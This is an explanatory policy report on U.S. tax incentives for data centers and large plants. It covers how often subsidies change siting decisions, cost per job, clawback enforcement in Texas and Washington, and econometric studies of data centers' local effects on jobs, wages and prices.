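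Jensen reasoned that companies could refuse to pay school districts much if they had a real alternative to the site, but not if they had already committed to it. Across 257 projects from 2002 to 2014, companies gave districts an average of 31 percent of their tax savings, though some gave almost nothing and others more than half. The chemical company BASF gave 2 percent for a project in one district and 27 percent when it expanded there seven years later, when it could less plausibly threaten to leave.

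Jensen tested the idea against the judgment of Lynn Moak, a consultant who had negotiated more than half of the 35 agreements that companies and districts had signed by 2007. Moak told a newspaper, "Frankly, I can think of only four that really needed the incentives", and named projects by Toyota, Texas Instruments, Samsung and the refiner Motiva. All four had given up 7 percent or less of their savings.

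Jensen then asked five people who had lobbied on the program or worked in Texas economic development which projects had needed the tax break. He used the projects on which they did not disagree to estimate how a company's chance of needing the tax break changed with the size of its payment. He applied that relationship to all 257 projects and concluded that only 15 percent would have gone to another state without the program.

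Dale Craymer, president of the business-backed Texas Taxpayers and Research Association, told the Texas Observer that Jensen's conclusions were "pre-determined" by his assumptions. He has a point, since a company might give up a third of its tax break and still need the rest. But Moak's list supports Jensen's reading of the payments, and Moak made a living from these agreements. Texas also capped the payments from late 2009, which made some later companies look more mobile than they were. Jensen notes that his 15 percent estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

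Over 65 percent of the applications listed competition from elsewhere in the United States, so even a project that needed the subsidy often brought Texas jobs that would otherwise have gone to another state. According to UT News' *Could the Death of a Corporate Handout in Texas Be a Turning* (2021), lawmakers had created the program in response to an apparent drop in the state's competitiveness that was actually a typo. The legislature did not renew the program in 2021.

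### What each additional job costs

Suppose a state pays a subsidy of S dollars per job on N jobs, and the but-for rate is b. The state spends S × N but gains only b × N jobs as a result. N cancels out, which leaves:

**cost per job attributable to the subsidy = subsidy per job ÷ but-for rate**

The next table applies this to North Carolina's completed grants and to a national set of large deals. *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) uses data on 543 such deals from 2002 to 2017, with an average subsidy of about $120,000 per promised job.

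| But-for rate | North Carolina, completed grants | Large deals nationally |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (every job depends on the subsidy) | $14,273 | $120,000 |
| 25% | $57,000 | $480,000 |
| 12.7% | $112,000 | $945,000 |
| 2% | $714,000 | $6 million |

The lower right of the table is probably too pessimistic. Bartik's range describes incentives of typical size, and a very large offer should change more decisions than a small one. The formula also assumes that companies that needed the subsidy employ as many people, on average, as those that didn't. In Texas, according to Moak, Toyota and Samsung needed it, while many of the other projects were wind farms with hardly any staff. The true cost per job is lower if the companies that needed the subsidy do most of the hiring, but higher if they hire workers away from local employers who can't replace them.

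### Whether the gains spread

A subsidy of several hundred thousand dollars per job could still pay off if a new plant makes the rest of the local economy grow. Officials often count on that growth. In 2008, Volkswagen agreed to build a factory in Chattanooga, Tennessee, promising 2,000 jobs and almost $1 billion of investment in exchange for a subsidy package worth $558 million. State officials predicted 14,000 jobs in total, or six more for every job at the plant.

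Slattery and Zidar compared Chattanooga's county with that of Huntsville, Alabama, the close runner-up for the Volkswagen plant. The two places should therefore show roughly what happens with and without the plant. Employment in transportation equipment manufacturing in Chattanooga's county rose from about 750 to nearly 3,500, which suggests that the promise of direct jobs was sound. The evidence for the 12,000 other jobs is much weaker. The same comparison for total employment gives a loss of 8,782 jobs relative to Huntsville, but this does not mean that Volkswagen destroyed jobs, because the two counties differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one factory's wider effect.

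Across many deals, differences between winning and runner-up counties that are unrelated to the subsidies should mostly average out. Slattery and Zidar found that winning counties gained about 1,500 more jobs in the subsidized company's industry than runner-up counties did, about the same as the average number promised. They found no strong evidence of growth in other industries or in the share of residents with jobs. House prices fell by about 4 percent relative to the runners-up, but that estimate is weak, and the decline may have begun before the deals.

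A county gains an estimated 1,500 jobs when a large employer arrives, but this estimate doesn't show that the subsidy brought the employer there. Showing that still requires the but-for rate, the share of subsidized companies that would not have come without the subsidy. A company may also name a runner-up that it never seriously considered.

Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2010), in *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers*, also compared winning and losing counties, but found a more hopeful result. They measured total factor productivity, or how much a plant produces from a given amount of labor, equipment and materials. Five years after a large new plant opened, existing plants in the winning county were 12 percent more productive than those in the losing county. The gain was larger for plants whose workers and technology were similar to the new plant's, perhaps because people and ideas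 could move between them. Labor costs also rose, so profits increased by less than productivity.

Both findings can be true, because existing factories can become more productive without hiring anyone. Greenstone and colleagues also chose places by the size of the investment they won, while Slattery and Zidar chose places by the size of the subsidy they gave. As subsidies became more common in the 2000s, governments gave more of them to projects that were not especially large.

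Slattery and Zidar applied their own methods to the earlier lists of large plants to check whether methods explained the difference. They found job growth beyond the plant's own industry, so the choice of cases probably matters more than the statistics. The 12 percent productivity estimate is also less certain than it appears. Slattery and Zidar cite work by the economist Carlianne Patrick showing that the estimate changes somewhat depending on which runners-up researchers include and how they treat earlier trends.

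Slattery and Zidar describe a study of grants in the United Kingdom, by Criscuolo and colleagues, that also found weaker effects at large companies. The study found that the grants raised employment but not productivity. The gains were concentrated in the smallest companies, because larger ones could take the money without changing what they did.

### From factories to data centers

These projects differ from data centers most in investment per worker. Volkswagen promised one job for every $500,000 invested, and Foxconn's 2017 plan implied one for every $769,000. Applied Digital's $3.6 billion campus in Boyce, with 200 promised permanent jobs, comes to $18 million per job. A subsidy that grows with investment will therefore cost far more per job at a data center than at a car factory.

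In the earlier Virginia example, a company that bought $150 million of computer equipment saved $7.95 million in state and local sales tax. With 50 permanent jobs, the exemption cost $159,000 per job for the first set of servers. If the exemption caused only 30 percent of those jobs, which is Georgia's estimated but-for rate, it cost $530,000 per job it caused, or $371,000 counting only the revenue lost on projects that would have come anyway. Including construction jobs would lower these figures, but those jobs are temporary.

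The Texas projects Jensen studied are the most similar to data centers in the older evidence. Nearly half were wind farms, and many of those were proposed with two jobs and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. Like data centers, they brought a lot of taxable property and very few workers. His 15 percent is half of Georgia's estimate, but there are reasons to expect a higher rate for data centers. A sales tax exemption covers most of what a data center buys, and a company that trains AI models can choose among many more places than a wind farm developer can.

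Some tax breaks also seem to matter less than companies have implied. Microsoft announced in January 2026 that it would stop seeking local tax breaks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?*. Local agencies in Georgia had already given the company tens of millions of dollars in property tax breaks. If Microsoft can do without them now, it probably did not need all of them before. The announcement is weaker evidence about state sales tax exemptions, which are often worth more.

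North Carolina's 48 percent is a poor guide to how many permanent jobs a data center will deliver. Developers usually promise few of these jobs, and an operating data center needs its technicians and guards. A developer is more likely to fall short by constructing two buildings instead of six, or by finishing years late. Foxconn is a more relevant cautionary example, because governments prepared for the full plan before the company had built much of it.

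The productivity gains that Greenstone and colleagues found are even harder to apply to data centers. They were largest where plants shared workers and technology, and 50 people in a data center have few chances to pass skills on to a local manufacturer. A forecast for a rural county shouldn't include such gains without evidence from data centers.

Poorer counties also tend to pay more per job. In Slattery and Zidar's data, counties with average wages below $40,000 gave more than $350,000 per job in the average deal, while those with average wages above $100,000 gave less than $100,000 per job. Poorer counties may have to offer more to attract companies, and a job may be worth more to their residents. But they also have the least money to lose if the company would have come anyway. Many of the remote places that can now compete for AI data centers are poor.

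Cost per job can also be the wrong test for a data center. Most officials want jobs from a factory, but a data center with 50 workers may still pay for a county's schools if the county taxes it. "These are not job generators — these are real estate tax generators," Lynn McKee, who directs the commercial real estate program at Georgia State University, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. McKee therefore thinks it would be foolish for local governments to give away much of the property tax.

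## Whether governments check the promises and recover the money

Wisconsin and North Carolina kept most of the money they had offered to companies that did not hire, because both states paid only after counting the jobs. But a sales tax exemption saves a company money on its first order of servers, often years before anyone counts its workers, so the state needs a clawback to collect the waived tax if the company breaks its promise. State laws and local contracts for data centers contain many clawbacks, but there is hardly any public record of governments recovering money.

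### How a clawback works

A clawback applies when a company breaches its terms, usually by falling short on jobs, wages or investment, but a closure can also trigger it. The law or contract also sets a date for measuring compliance. Texas gives a data center five years to meet its requirements, and Washington State gives it six years from the date of its exemption certificate. In Warrenton, Missouri, a five-year period starts when each phase of the project gets its certificate of occupancy, and the developer must maintain the jobs as well as create them. Without a requirement to maintain jobs, a company may have to meet its jobs target only on the measurement date.

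How a program defines a job can matter as much as how many jobs it requires. *Data Center Equipment* (2017), by the Washington legislature's audit committee (JLARC, a different body from Virginia's JLARC), describes the definition in the state's program for rural counties. A job had to be a new permanent position of 40 hours a week, with health coverage and pay of at least 150 percent of the county's income per person. A month after creating the program in 2010, lawmakers also let companies count security and maintenance contractors, according to an investigation by The Seattle Times and ProPublica. In a typical Virginia building, about half of the 50 workers are contractors, so a rule like Washington's could raise the count of qualifying jobs from about 25 to 50.

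Governments then have to verify the number of jobs. Texas companies certify their own plans, and the state comptroller, who collects the state's taxes, audits them afterward. El Paso receives an employment report from the developer and may inspect the site once a year, escorted by the developer's staff. A company that falls short usually gets a set time, called a cure period, to fix the problem before penalties apply. In the agreements that the Federation of American Scientists compared, cure periods run from 15 days in DeKalb, Illinois, to 90 days in Marysville, Ohio. A company could make a late payment in that time but probably couldn't recruit 20 technicians.

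The clawback terms set how much a company owes if it creates fewer jobs than it promised. A proportional clawback recovers a share of the subsidy equal to the share of promised jobs that are missing, while an all-or-nothing clawback recovers the full subsidy. Under Washington's rural program, which is all-or-nothing, a company that misses its job target immediately owes all the tax it has avoided, according to a bill report from the Washington State Legislature.

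The Virginia company in the earlier example saved $7.95 million in sales tax on $150 million of computer equipment. If it announced 50 permanent jobs and has 30 on the measurement date, it is 40 percent short.

| Terms | Company repays | Company keeps | Subsidy per job created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $3.18 million | $4.77 million | $159,000 |
| All-or-nothing | $7.95 million | $0 | $0 |
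| Contract requires only 30 of the 50 announced jobs | $0 | $7.95 million | $265,000 |

Under the proportional terms, the state ends up paying the same subsidy per job that it agreed to in the deal, but the company has little reason to hire the missing workers. If each worker costs $100,000 a year, the 20 missing workers would cost $2 million a year, so the repayment equals about 19 months of that cost. A company that can run its building with 30 people will probably prefer to repay. Under the all-or-nothing terms, it would owe about four years of that cost, so it might hire 20 people it doesn't need, at least until the measurement date.

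All-or-nothing terms also treat a company with 49 jobs the same as a company with none. Officials may hesitate to impose the full penalty for a near miss, and a company that is far behind has no reason to hire anyone unless it can reach the target.

Unless the law adds interest, a company that repays the full amount has still had the benefit of an interest-free loan. At 5 percent a year, the use of $7.95 million for five years is worth about $2.2 million.

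### Texas audits 20 of 138

By July 2026, Texas had certified 138 data centers for its sales tax exemption and audited 20, The Texas Tribune reported from a state Senate hearing. Six were in breach. At least four had not created the required jobs, one had built a facility that was too small, and one had told the state that a power agreement it needed had fallen through.

Other accounts of the hearing differ. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says all six breaches concerned jobs. Red River Radio's *Lawmakers Question Skyrocketing Costs of Texas Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) says the six projects either did not comply or withdrew. Gainey reports that the 20 include audits still under way. If so, the number of breaches could rise.

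Six out of 20 is a high rate, but it may not apply to the other 118 data centers. The comptroller's office did not choose the 20 at random. It has checked so few because many data centers joined the program within the past five years and have not reached their deadlines. The newer ones are larger on average, so they should more easily reach a fixed number of jobs.

The required number of jobs is low. A data center of at least 100,000 square feet must create 20 jobs paying at least 120 percent of the area's median salary and invest $200 million. A larger category requires 40 jobs and $500 million. Brad Reynolds, the comptroller's chief revenue estimator, told senators that "clearly some of them have difficulty achieving the 20".

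Companies have had much less difficulty meeting their investment requirements. Reynolds described nine projects that had to invest a combined $2.7 billion and invested more than $9.1 billion, or about $1 billion each. A company with $1 billion in taxable spending would save $63 million in state sales tax and would still have to create only 20 or 40 jobs. Virginia's auditors found a similar gap in the state's grants to companies in many industries. Virginia Business reports that 63 percent of the companies made the investments they promised, but only 28 percent met their job goals and 41 percent met their wage goals.

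Texas data centers that fail an audit are supposed to repay the tax they avoided. Gainey reports one repayment order, for nearly $5.6 million, against a company that had voluntarily surrendered its certification. At the state's 6.25 percent rate, that is the tax on about $90 million of purchases, less than half the required minimum investment, so the company had probably dropped or shrunk its project. The order equals about two days of the exemption's cost to Texas, which was about $1 billion in fiscal 2025.

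Kidder Mathews, a commercial real estate firm, concludes that public reporting has not established any case in which a government enforced a data center clawback and recovered a disclosed sum. The Texas order comes closest, but an order to repay does not show that the money was repaid.

The comptroller's office expects to certify about ten more data centers a month. At that rate, starting in 2031 it will have to check about 120 five-year deadlines a year, six times the total number of audits it had begun by July 2026.

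The audits have affected the politics of the exemption more than its recipients. Senator Joan Huffman, who chairs the finance committee, plans to file a bill in 2027 to reform or repeal the exemption, and Holland & Knight expects lawmakers to consider applying changes to existing projects. Governor Greg Abbott has promoted a separate data center audit, but *Texas' data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support* (Cobler, 2026) reported that key details were missing, so it may not cover the job requirements. Sarah Eckhardt will soon replace Don Huffines as comptroller because he lost the November election, according to *Comptroller Huffines' move to limit data tax will cost Texas $18 billion* (Cobler, 2026).

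### Washington's secret job counts

Washington's clawback is severe, but its job target is small. The original 2010 law required 35 jobs at each data center. An amendment a month later changed the requirement to 35 jobs or three jobs per 20,000 square feet of server space, whichever was less. The smallest eligible data center, with 20,000 square feet of servers, needs three jobs, one with 100,000 square feet needs 15, and the largest needs 35. A building's owner and tenants can each claim the exemption if the building as a whole has enough workers, even if only one of them hired anyone.

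In 2017, Washington's JLARC estimated that companies in the program would have to create a total of 260 jobs. The exemption was costing $53.3 million a year, or $205,000 per required job. The auditors could not say whether the companies would comply, because the earliest six-year deadline had just passed. They had reports from 13 recipients, which together had to create an estimated 111 jobs. The auditors estimated that between 70 and 127 jobs met the pay standard, so these recipients might have missed their combined target by more than a third or exceeded it.

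The public cannot check whether companies met their hiring requirements. The state's Department of Revenue keeps the date of each exemption certificate confidential, so outsiders don't know when a company's six years run out. ProPublica reported that by 2024 the department had reviewed hiring by 26 recipients, but it would not name them or say whether any had fallen short. The legislature's auditors canceled a planned review of the rural program in 2023.

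The job figures the department did publish were misleading. Its report for 2022 attributed 108,320 jobs to 22 companies that used the exemption, because it counted everyone those companies employed in Washington. That included all 70,379 Microsoft employees in the state, most of whom have nothing to do with running data centers. When the reporters asked Microsoft, it said it employed 417 people in its Washington data centers. Microsoft saved nearly $68.4 million in tax in 2023, or about $164,000 per data center job.

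The companies may still have met their targets. The Washington State Department of Revenue (2025) counts about 900 direct data center jobs in the town of Quincy alone, far more than the 260 required across the whole program in 2017. But that total covers the local industry, and extra jobs at one large employer do not count toward another company's target.

The legislature created a separate exemption in 2022 for King, Pierce and Snohomish counties, which include Seattle and its suburbs. Auditors examined this one more thoroughly in JLARC's *2026 tax preference review* (2026), published in July, and The Daily Chronicle's *Data center tax breaks siphoned millions from Washington state budget, report says* (2026) covers their presentation to the audit committee on December 2. Companies saved an estimated $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026 and reported 53 new jobs that met the state's pay standard,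 along with nearly 300 temporary construction jobs. That comes to $800,000 per permanent job. All the recipients used the exemption to refurbish existing data centers rather than build new ones.

The auditors recommend letting the exemption expire on June 30, 2028, the date given in JLARC's *2026 tax preference performance reviews*. They also found some benefit, because the refurbished data centers paid more property tax and likely more public utility tax. The companies reported the 53 jobs themselves, and comparing that number with $42.4 million assumes that every job and every dollar resulted from the exemption. Some of the refurbishments would probably have happened without the exemption, in which case it created fewer jobs and cost the state less revenue than those totals.

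The legislature restricted the exemption to new construction earlier in 2026. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the remaining tax breaks and prohibit public agencies from signing NDAs about data centers (Robinson, 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*). As in Texas, the main response to the audit has been to change the rules for future projects.

### What other states publish

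Many states do not even publish what their data center tax breaks cost. In 2025, the watchdog group Good Jobs First found that 12 of the 32 states with such tax breaks had not published the cost for any year (LeRoy and Tarczynska, *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, 2025). By the next survey the number had risen to 14, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Indiana, North Carolina and Utah failed to report in both years.

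The increase may not mean states became more secretive, because more states had tax breaks by 2026. If Good Jobs First was counting the 38 states listed by the National Conference of State Legislatures, the share that published nothing stayed at about 37 percent. Iowa also counted as a reporting state in 2025 but not in 2026, though its latest figure in 2025 was from 2020.

LeRoy and Tarczynska give several reasons for the gaps. Some state agencies never receive the data. Others can't publish it because of privacy laws, especially when only a few companies claim the tax break, and some agencies have no duty to report it. Good Jobs First argues that most of the states that don't disclose their losses are violating a national accounting standard, GASB Statement 77, which requires governments to disclose revenue lost through tax abatement agreements. That depends on whether an exemption counts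 as an agreement. LeRoy and Tarczynska argue that it does, because the company commits to invest or hire in return. But they also describe the exemptions as virtually automatic, and a state could reply that a tax rule open to everyone who qualifies is not an agreement.

Washington is one of only three states that regularly separate the state and local costs of their exemptions, and it also publishes how much each company saves. But it keeps the number of jobs at each site secret, so the published figures don't show whether a company kept its hiring promise. Illinois reports the number of jobs at each site every year and Nevada every two years, according to ProPublica. Residents there can compare a company's announcement with its headcount, even if the state never does. Washington lawmakers rejected proposals for similar reporting in 2009 and 2017.

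### Why so little money comes back

A company can fall far short of the number in its press release and still meet its legal target. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) reports that Meta planned 100 operating jobs at its El Paso data center, but the city's contract requires 50. If Meta hired 60 people, it would miss its public figure by 40 percent and owe nothing. LeRoy and Tarczynska note that most states wrote their thresholds when data centers were much smaller, so almost every new one now qualifies easily. In the Texas audits, however, several companies missed a target of only 20 jobs.

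States also depend on companies to report on themselves, and state officials check years later. In Texas, companies helped reveal at least two of the known problems when one surrendered its certification and another reported its failed power agreement. If auditors are busy elsewhere, they may never seriously check a company that says nothing.

Governments sometimes lower a company's targets before it can miss them. Wisconsin did this when it renegotiated Foxconn's contract. Washington lawmakers did it for a whole industry with the 2010 amendment, which they passed without a public hearing. In 2015 they rejected a bill to raise the job requirement, and in 2022 they lowered the pay standard for new projects from 150 to 125 percent of the area's average income.

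Secrecy makes it easier for officials to avoid looking at job numbers. Washington law lets the governor and the chairs of two legislative committees see the confidential job counts. Reporters contacted the people who had chaired those committees since 2017. Three said they had not checked the counts, two did not respond and one did not remember. The governor's office had no record of asking for them.

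Some officials also fear driving the industry away. Phil Rockefeller, one of the few Washington legislators who voted against the original exemption, said lobbyists warned, "we may go somewhere else". The threat had some substance, since Microsoft announced in 2009 that it was moving its Azure cloud servers out of the state, blaming local tax laws. Lawmakers passed the exemption the following year. This fear explains why legislators write lenient terms. It is weaker evidence about how tax officials enforce those terms, because a statute tells the officials what to collect.

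### Whether strict terms deter investment

Companies have a reasonable objection to job targets. George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report* (2022) describes a reported trend of companies sharing employees among several of their data centers, sometimes in different jurisdictions. A technician who looks after three buildings may count at only one. Job minimums could therefore discourage small data centers, including those suited to rural areas, according to the report. Shared staff might also explain why a large building in Texas could fail to show 20 jobs.

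Virginia's legislative auditors accepted part of this argument. According to VACo, the association of Virginia's counties, the auditors recommended lowering or removing the job minimum in distressed areas. They also recommended requiring every data center to report its employment, investment and tax savings. A state can do both, because a company that reports having few workers loses only some good publicity.

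The more likely a company thinks it is to break its promise, the more a clawback should deter it. If the Virginia company in the example thinks it has a 10 percent chance of missing its target, an all-or-nothing clawback reduces the expected value of its tax break by about $800,000, from $7.95 million to $7.16 million, which is a small change on a $150 million purchase. The cost is higher for a colocation owner, whose tenants do much of the hiring, and for a developer whose lenders dislike the risk of a large bill in year six.

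Washington State's experience provides some evidence that companies respond to the tax break itself. When its rural exemption lapsed in 2011 and 2012, several technology companies built or expanded in Oregon, which has no sales tax. But losing an exemption is a much bigger change for a company than having to prove it has earned the exemption.

### Whether local agreements are easier to enforce

A community benefit agreement has some advantages over a state tax law because it names the developer, the payments and the deadlines, and the local government can sue if the developer breaks it. Brookings recommends making these agreements legally binding, tying tax abatements to job numbers and not using NDAs to keep the terms secret. Brookings also cites a proposal to fine companies up to $50,000 a day for willful violations.

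Cash is the easiest promise to enforce because it is clear whether the money arrived on the agreed date. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, a letter of credit backs the $20 million in payments, so a bank has committed to pay if the developer doesn't. The community payments in Festus, Missouri, however, depend on the developer's tax abatement, so a later council that withdrew the abatement would lose the payments too.

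The Federation of American Scientists concludes that none of the ten data center agreements it compared has binding employment terms, but the terms it lists for three of them include penalties. El Paso and Warrenton have clawbacks. St. Louis provides for liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance, if the developer hires too few people or produces less tax revenue than projected, although parts of that agreement may still be under negotiation. In the other seven agreements, the employment terms are estimates, plans, minimums with no stated penalty, or missing altogether. Lancaster's, for example, lists 150 expected employees in its background section and leaves the hiring plan for later.

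The penalties also depend on information that the developer controls. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, receives a certified count of employees and their wages every year, but Festus has no continuing right to reports or audits. DeKalb must let the developer review public records requests and redact records or refuse to release them. The Federation of American Scientists had to file records requests to get nine of the ten agreements, so residents of those places may not know which terms they could ask their council to enforce.

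Some contracts protect the developer from the consequences of a breach. Pima County, Arizona, cannot ask a court to make the developer keep its promises, and Festus has given up any claim for indirect losses. In Marysville, the developer can transfer the agreement to an affiliate without the city's approval and be free of liability once it gives notice. Contracts can also restrict the government. If Frederick County, Maryland, passes a zoning rule that reduces what the developer can build, the county is automatically in breach and the developer's deadlines stop running.

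Marysville has the most detailed protection against a closure. If the data center stops operating for more than a year, the city can recover up to all of the tax it waived for that year and the two years before, with a lien on the property as security. A company that left in the tenth year of its 15-year exemption would keep seven years of savings. Nobody knows how well such terms work, because the agreements are new. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed local officials and others, several of whom could not name a data center that had closed.

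## What happens to jobs, wages and prices after a data center opens

Auditing every data center in a state would show how many people work in them, but not how many jobs a county gained on net. Four recent studies estimate that number from American employment records, whereas input-output models assume it.

According to the best current estimate, a typical county gains roughly 100 to 200 jobs, wages do not change, and home prices rise by 2 to 5 percent. Other studies find larger job gains, mainly in metropolitan areas. Studies disagree on whether electricity prices rise or fall.

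### Why counting jobs before and after misleads

Developers tend to choose counties that are already growing. In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) found that private employment grew 13.6 percent between 2003 and 2007 in counties that received their first large data center in 2008 or later, compared with 7.8 percent in counties that never got one.

Suppose a county has 100,000 jobs when a data center opens and 112,000 six years later. The number of jobs a researcher credits to the data center depends on how many jobs they estimate the county would have had without it.

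| Comparison | Jobs expected without the data center | Jobs credited to it |
|---|---|---|
| The same county before the opening | 100,000 | 12,000 |
| Counties without a data center, which grew 8% | 108,000 | 4,000 |
| Counties that had been growing as fast as this one, which grew 11% | 111,000 | 1,000 |

These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Economists call the calculation in the second row difference-in-differences:

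**effect = change in the host county − change in the comparison counties**

The subtraction removes anything that affects all the counties equally, such as a recession. It gives the right answer only if the host county would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the others, an assumption known as parallel trends. Researchers can't observe how the host county would have grown without the data center, so they check whether it was growing at the same rate as the others before the opening.

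In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Hicks applied this method to all 254 Texas counties. He took the dates from the state's list of subsidized data centers and used federal records of quarterly employment by industry from 2000 to 2024. In *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel*, Yue and Zeng (2026) describe a national study that compares counties before and after their first data center with similar counties that have none.

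Bahar and Wright used a different method, synthetic control, in the May 2026 version of their study. They compared each host county with a weighted average of counties without large data centers, such as 60 percent of one and 40 percent of another. They chose the weights so that employment in the artificial county tracked employment in the host county as closely as possible before the data center opened. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the opening. This version covered about 770 facilities and 93 host counties, with employment data from 2003 to 2024, and left out established hubs such as Northern Virginia. If a developer chose a county because it foresaw growth that past employment didn't reflect, this method could attribute that growth to the data center.

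Bahar and Wright have since revised the study, and Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes the new results. The revision covers about 1,500 facilities over the same years. It compares places where companies built data centers with places where they canceled 52 announced projects. Developers had judged both groups suitable, so both should have the cheap land, power and recent growth they look for. Slattery and Zidar used runner-up counties for the same reason. But a developer may cancel a project when the local economy weakens, which would make the completed data centers look more beneficial than they are.

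Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to avoid the developer's choice altogether. They looked for something that influences where data centers go but should not otherwise affect a county's economy. Their method, a shift-share instrument, multiplies a fixed trait of each county (the share) by growth in the industry elsewhere (the shift). In the May 2026 version, they used two such products to predict how much each county's data center revenue would grow after 1995:

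- the county's closeness to a long-distance fiber-optic hub × the growth of data center revenue in China
- the county's share of the country's urban college population in 1980 × the growth of data center revenue in the rest of the world

They then measured how employment and prices changed with only the predicted part of data center growth. A promising economy in Ohio cannot cause a data center boom in China, so the prediction should not reflect developers' judgment of the local economy.

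But growth in China over any one period is the same for every county, so all the differences between counties come from their distance to fiber and their number of college-educated city residents in 1980. Counties with many such residents probably grew for reasons unrelated to data centers. Bahar and Wright found this problem with a similar instrument based on high-voltage substations. The instrument also predicted growth in finance and manufacturing, which data centers should hardly affect, so they stopped relying on it.

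Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced their instrument with one based on historical access points to the fiber network and on terrain where long-distance routes were cheap to build. The new instrument is more convincing because, they report, it does not systematically predict how counties were doing before the modern expansion of data centers. They still find positive effects on employment, construction and wages.

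### The results side by side

| Study | Places and years | Jobs | Pay | Home prices | Electricity prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | 254 Texas counties, 2000–2024 | No detectable net gain in information; about 195 in nonresidential building per opening | – | – | – |
| Bahar and Wright, May 2026 (superseded) | 93 host counties, 2003–2024 | Private employment up 4–5% | Up about 3% | No clear change | – |
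| Brookings, the current revision of Bahar and Wright | About 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects, 2003–2024 | Roughly 100–200 in a typical county | No change | Up 2–5% | – |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May 2026 | About 3,100 counties, 1995–2020 | Up 3.9%; unclear within states | Total wages up 5.9% | Up | Up; no clear effect within states |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after their first data center | Up 3.5% in the long term; 4.1% in metropolitan counties, negligible elsewhere | Up 5% in the long term | – | Up about 5% where measurable |

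A dash means the study gives no estimate. The percentages from Alvarez and colleagues are for each 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data center revenue, so they are not directly comparable with the others. By 2020, revenue in the average county with a data center had gone through about two and a half such increases. At 3.9 percent each, that would be about 10 percent more employment over 25 years.

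### How the job estimate shrank

Bahar and Wright found a 15 percent gain in private employment when they simply compared counties with and without data centers. Synthetic control estimated a gain of 4.2 percent after six years, and two other methods gave about 5 percent. Most of the apparent gain was therefore growth the host counties would have had anyway.

Even the 4.2 percent estimate was probably too high. Bahar and Wright calculated that it amounted to about 4,400 jobs in the median host county. These counties had a median of two large facilities, and Bahar and Wright's middle assumption was 125 workers per facility, so 4,400 jobs would be about 18 for every data center worker. Their separate estimate for counties with only hyperscale data centers was more believable, at about 2.3 additional jobs for every data center job.

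In the same results, total employment rose 5.8 percent in counties with one large data center but only 2.5 percent in counties with several. If data centers were causing the growth, counties with several should have gained jobs at least as fast as counties with one.

Bahar and Wright also assigned imaginary opening dates to 300 counties without data centers and ran the same analysis. After six years, 63 percent of these counties had a gap at least as large as the average for the real host counties. The test is hard to pass because employment varies much more in a single county than in an average of 90 counties, and Bahar and Wright called the result inconclusive. Still, nobody could tell from one county's job numbers whether a data center had opened there.

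In the revision, employment in data processing rises by 56 percent over the first decade and employment in telecommunications by 43 percent. These percentages are large because both industries are small in most counties. A county with 150 workers in each industry would gain about 84 jobs in data processing and 65 in telecommunications, or roughly 150 in all. That total is in the middle of the range Brookings gives for a typical county.

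The finding changed less than the drop from 4,400 jobs to between 100 and 200 suggests, because the larger number covered every private employer and the smaller one covers only the industries closest to data centers. The nearest equivalent to the smaller number in the May version was about 500 additional jobs in the information sector, which also includes publishing, film and broadcasting. Bahar and Wright had already warned in the trade magazine *Site Selection* that the jobs result was the "least settled" of their findings.

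The revision is more reliable because it has a better comparison group and a larger sample. It leaves open how many jobs appear at restaurants, shops and other businesses less directly tied to the data center, but it gives officials no basis for expecting thousands.

### Why Texas showed no net gain

Hicks found no statistically detectable effect on information-sector employment when a data center opened. His estimate for the whole sector was slightly below zero. His estimate for data processing alone was a gain of 153 jobs, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero.

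The figure of 153 is in the same range as the revised national study's estimate, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A gain of 150 jobs is hard to detect in one state, especially in large counties where information employment can change by more than that in an ordinary year, so failing to detect a gain doesn't show that there was none.

Hicks has another reason to think the net job gain is close to zero. He found that after an opening, quarterly employment rose in the narrower industry that includes data center operators but not in the information sector as a whole. Other information employers in the county must therefore have lost about as many jobs as that industry gained. Some of those jobs may have been reclassified rather than lost. Since 2010, the country has gained 256,000 jobs in data processing and lost 294,000 in wired telecommunications, and Hicks suggests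 that some of the same people may be doing similar work under a new industry code.

His clearest finding is that each opening added about 195 jobs in nonresidential building, the industry most likely to build data centers. Counties with and without data centers had followed similar trends in that industry beforehand. He could not detect a net gain in construction as a whole. Concrete workers and electricians can switch from building houses to building data centers within a few months, so some of the 195 jobs may have shifted from other local building sites.

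Hicks concludes that job creation cannot justify tax incentives for data centers and that governments should suspend the incentives until there is more research. His results for Texas support the conclusion about jobs. He did not estimate tax revenue, which determines whether the incentives are worthwhile apart from jobs.

### Where the other studies find larger gains

Alvarez and colleagues estimated positive effects on employment in all four periods they examined, though the estimate for 1995 to 2015 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Construction gained most in the periods ending in 2005 and 2010, while gains in data processing were clear only in those ending in 2015 and 2020. This order fits the move from building data centers to operating them.

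The employment result weakens when Alvarez and colleagues compare counties only with others in the same state (state fixed effects). Data centers cluster in a few states, including Texas and Virginia, so if a state like Texas grows quickly for other reasons, a national comparison may overstate the effect of its data centers. Within states, the effect on total employment falls from 3.9 to 2.6 percent and is no longer statistically significant. The effect on construction almost disappears, but the effect on data processing remains large, at about 25 percent. The evidence for job growth is therefore stronger in and around data centers than in the rest of the economy.

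Yue and Zeng found that employment rose by only 0.9 percent in the first three years after a county's first data center opened, and by 3.5 percent in the longer term. The gradual rise could mean that suppliers took time to move in, or that the county was growing faster than the comparison places for other reasons. Alvarez and colleagues raise the second possibility as an objection to the study, because companies choose sites partly for their expected growth.

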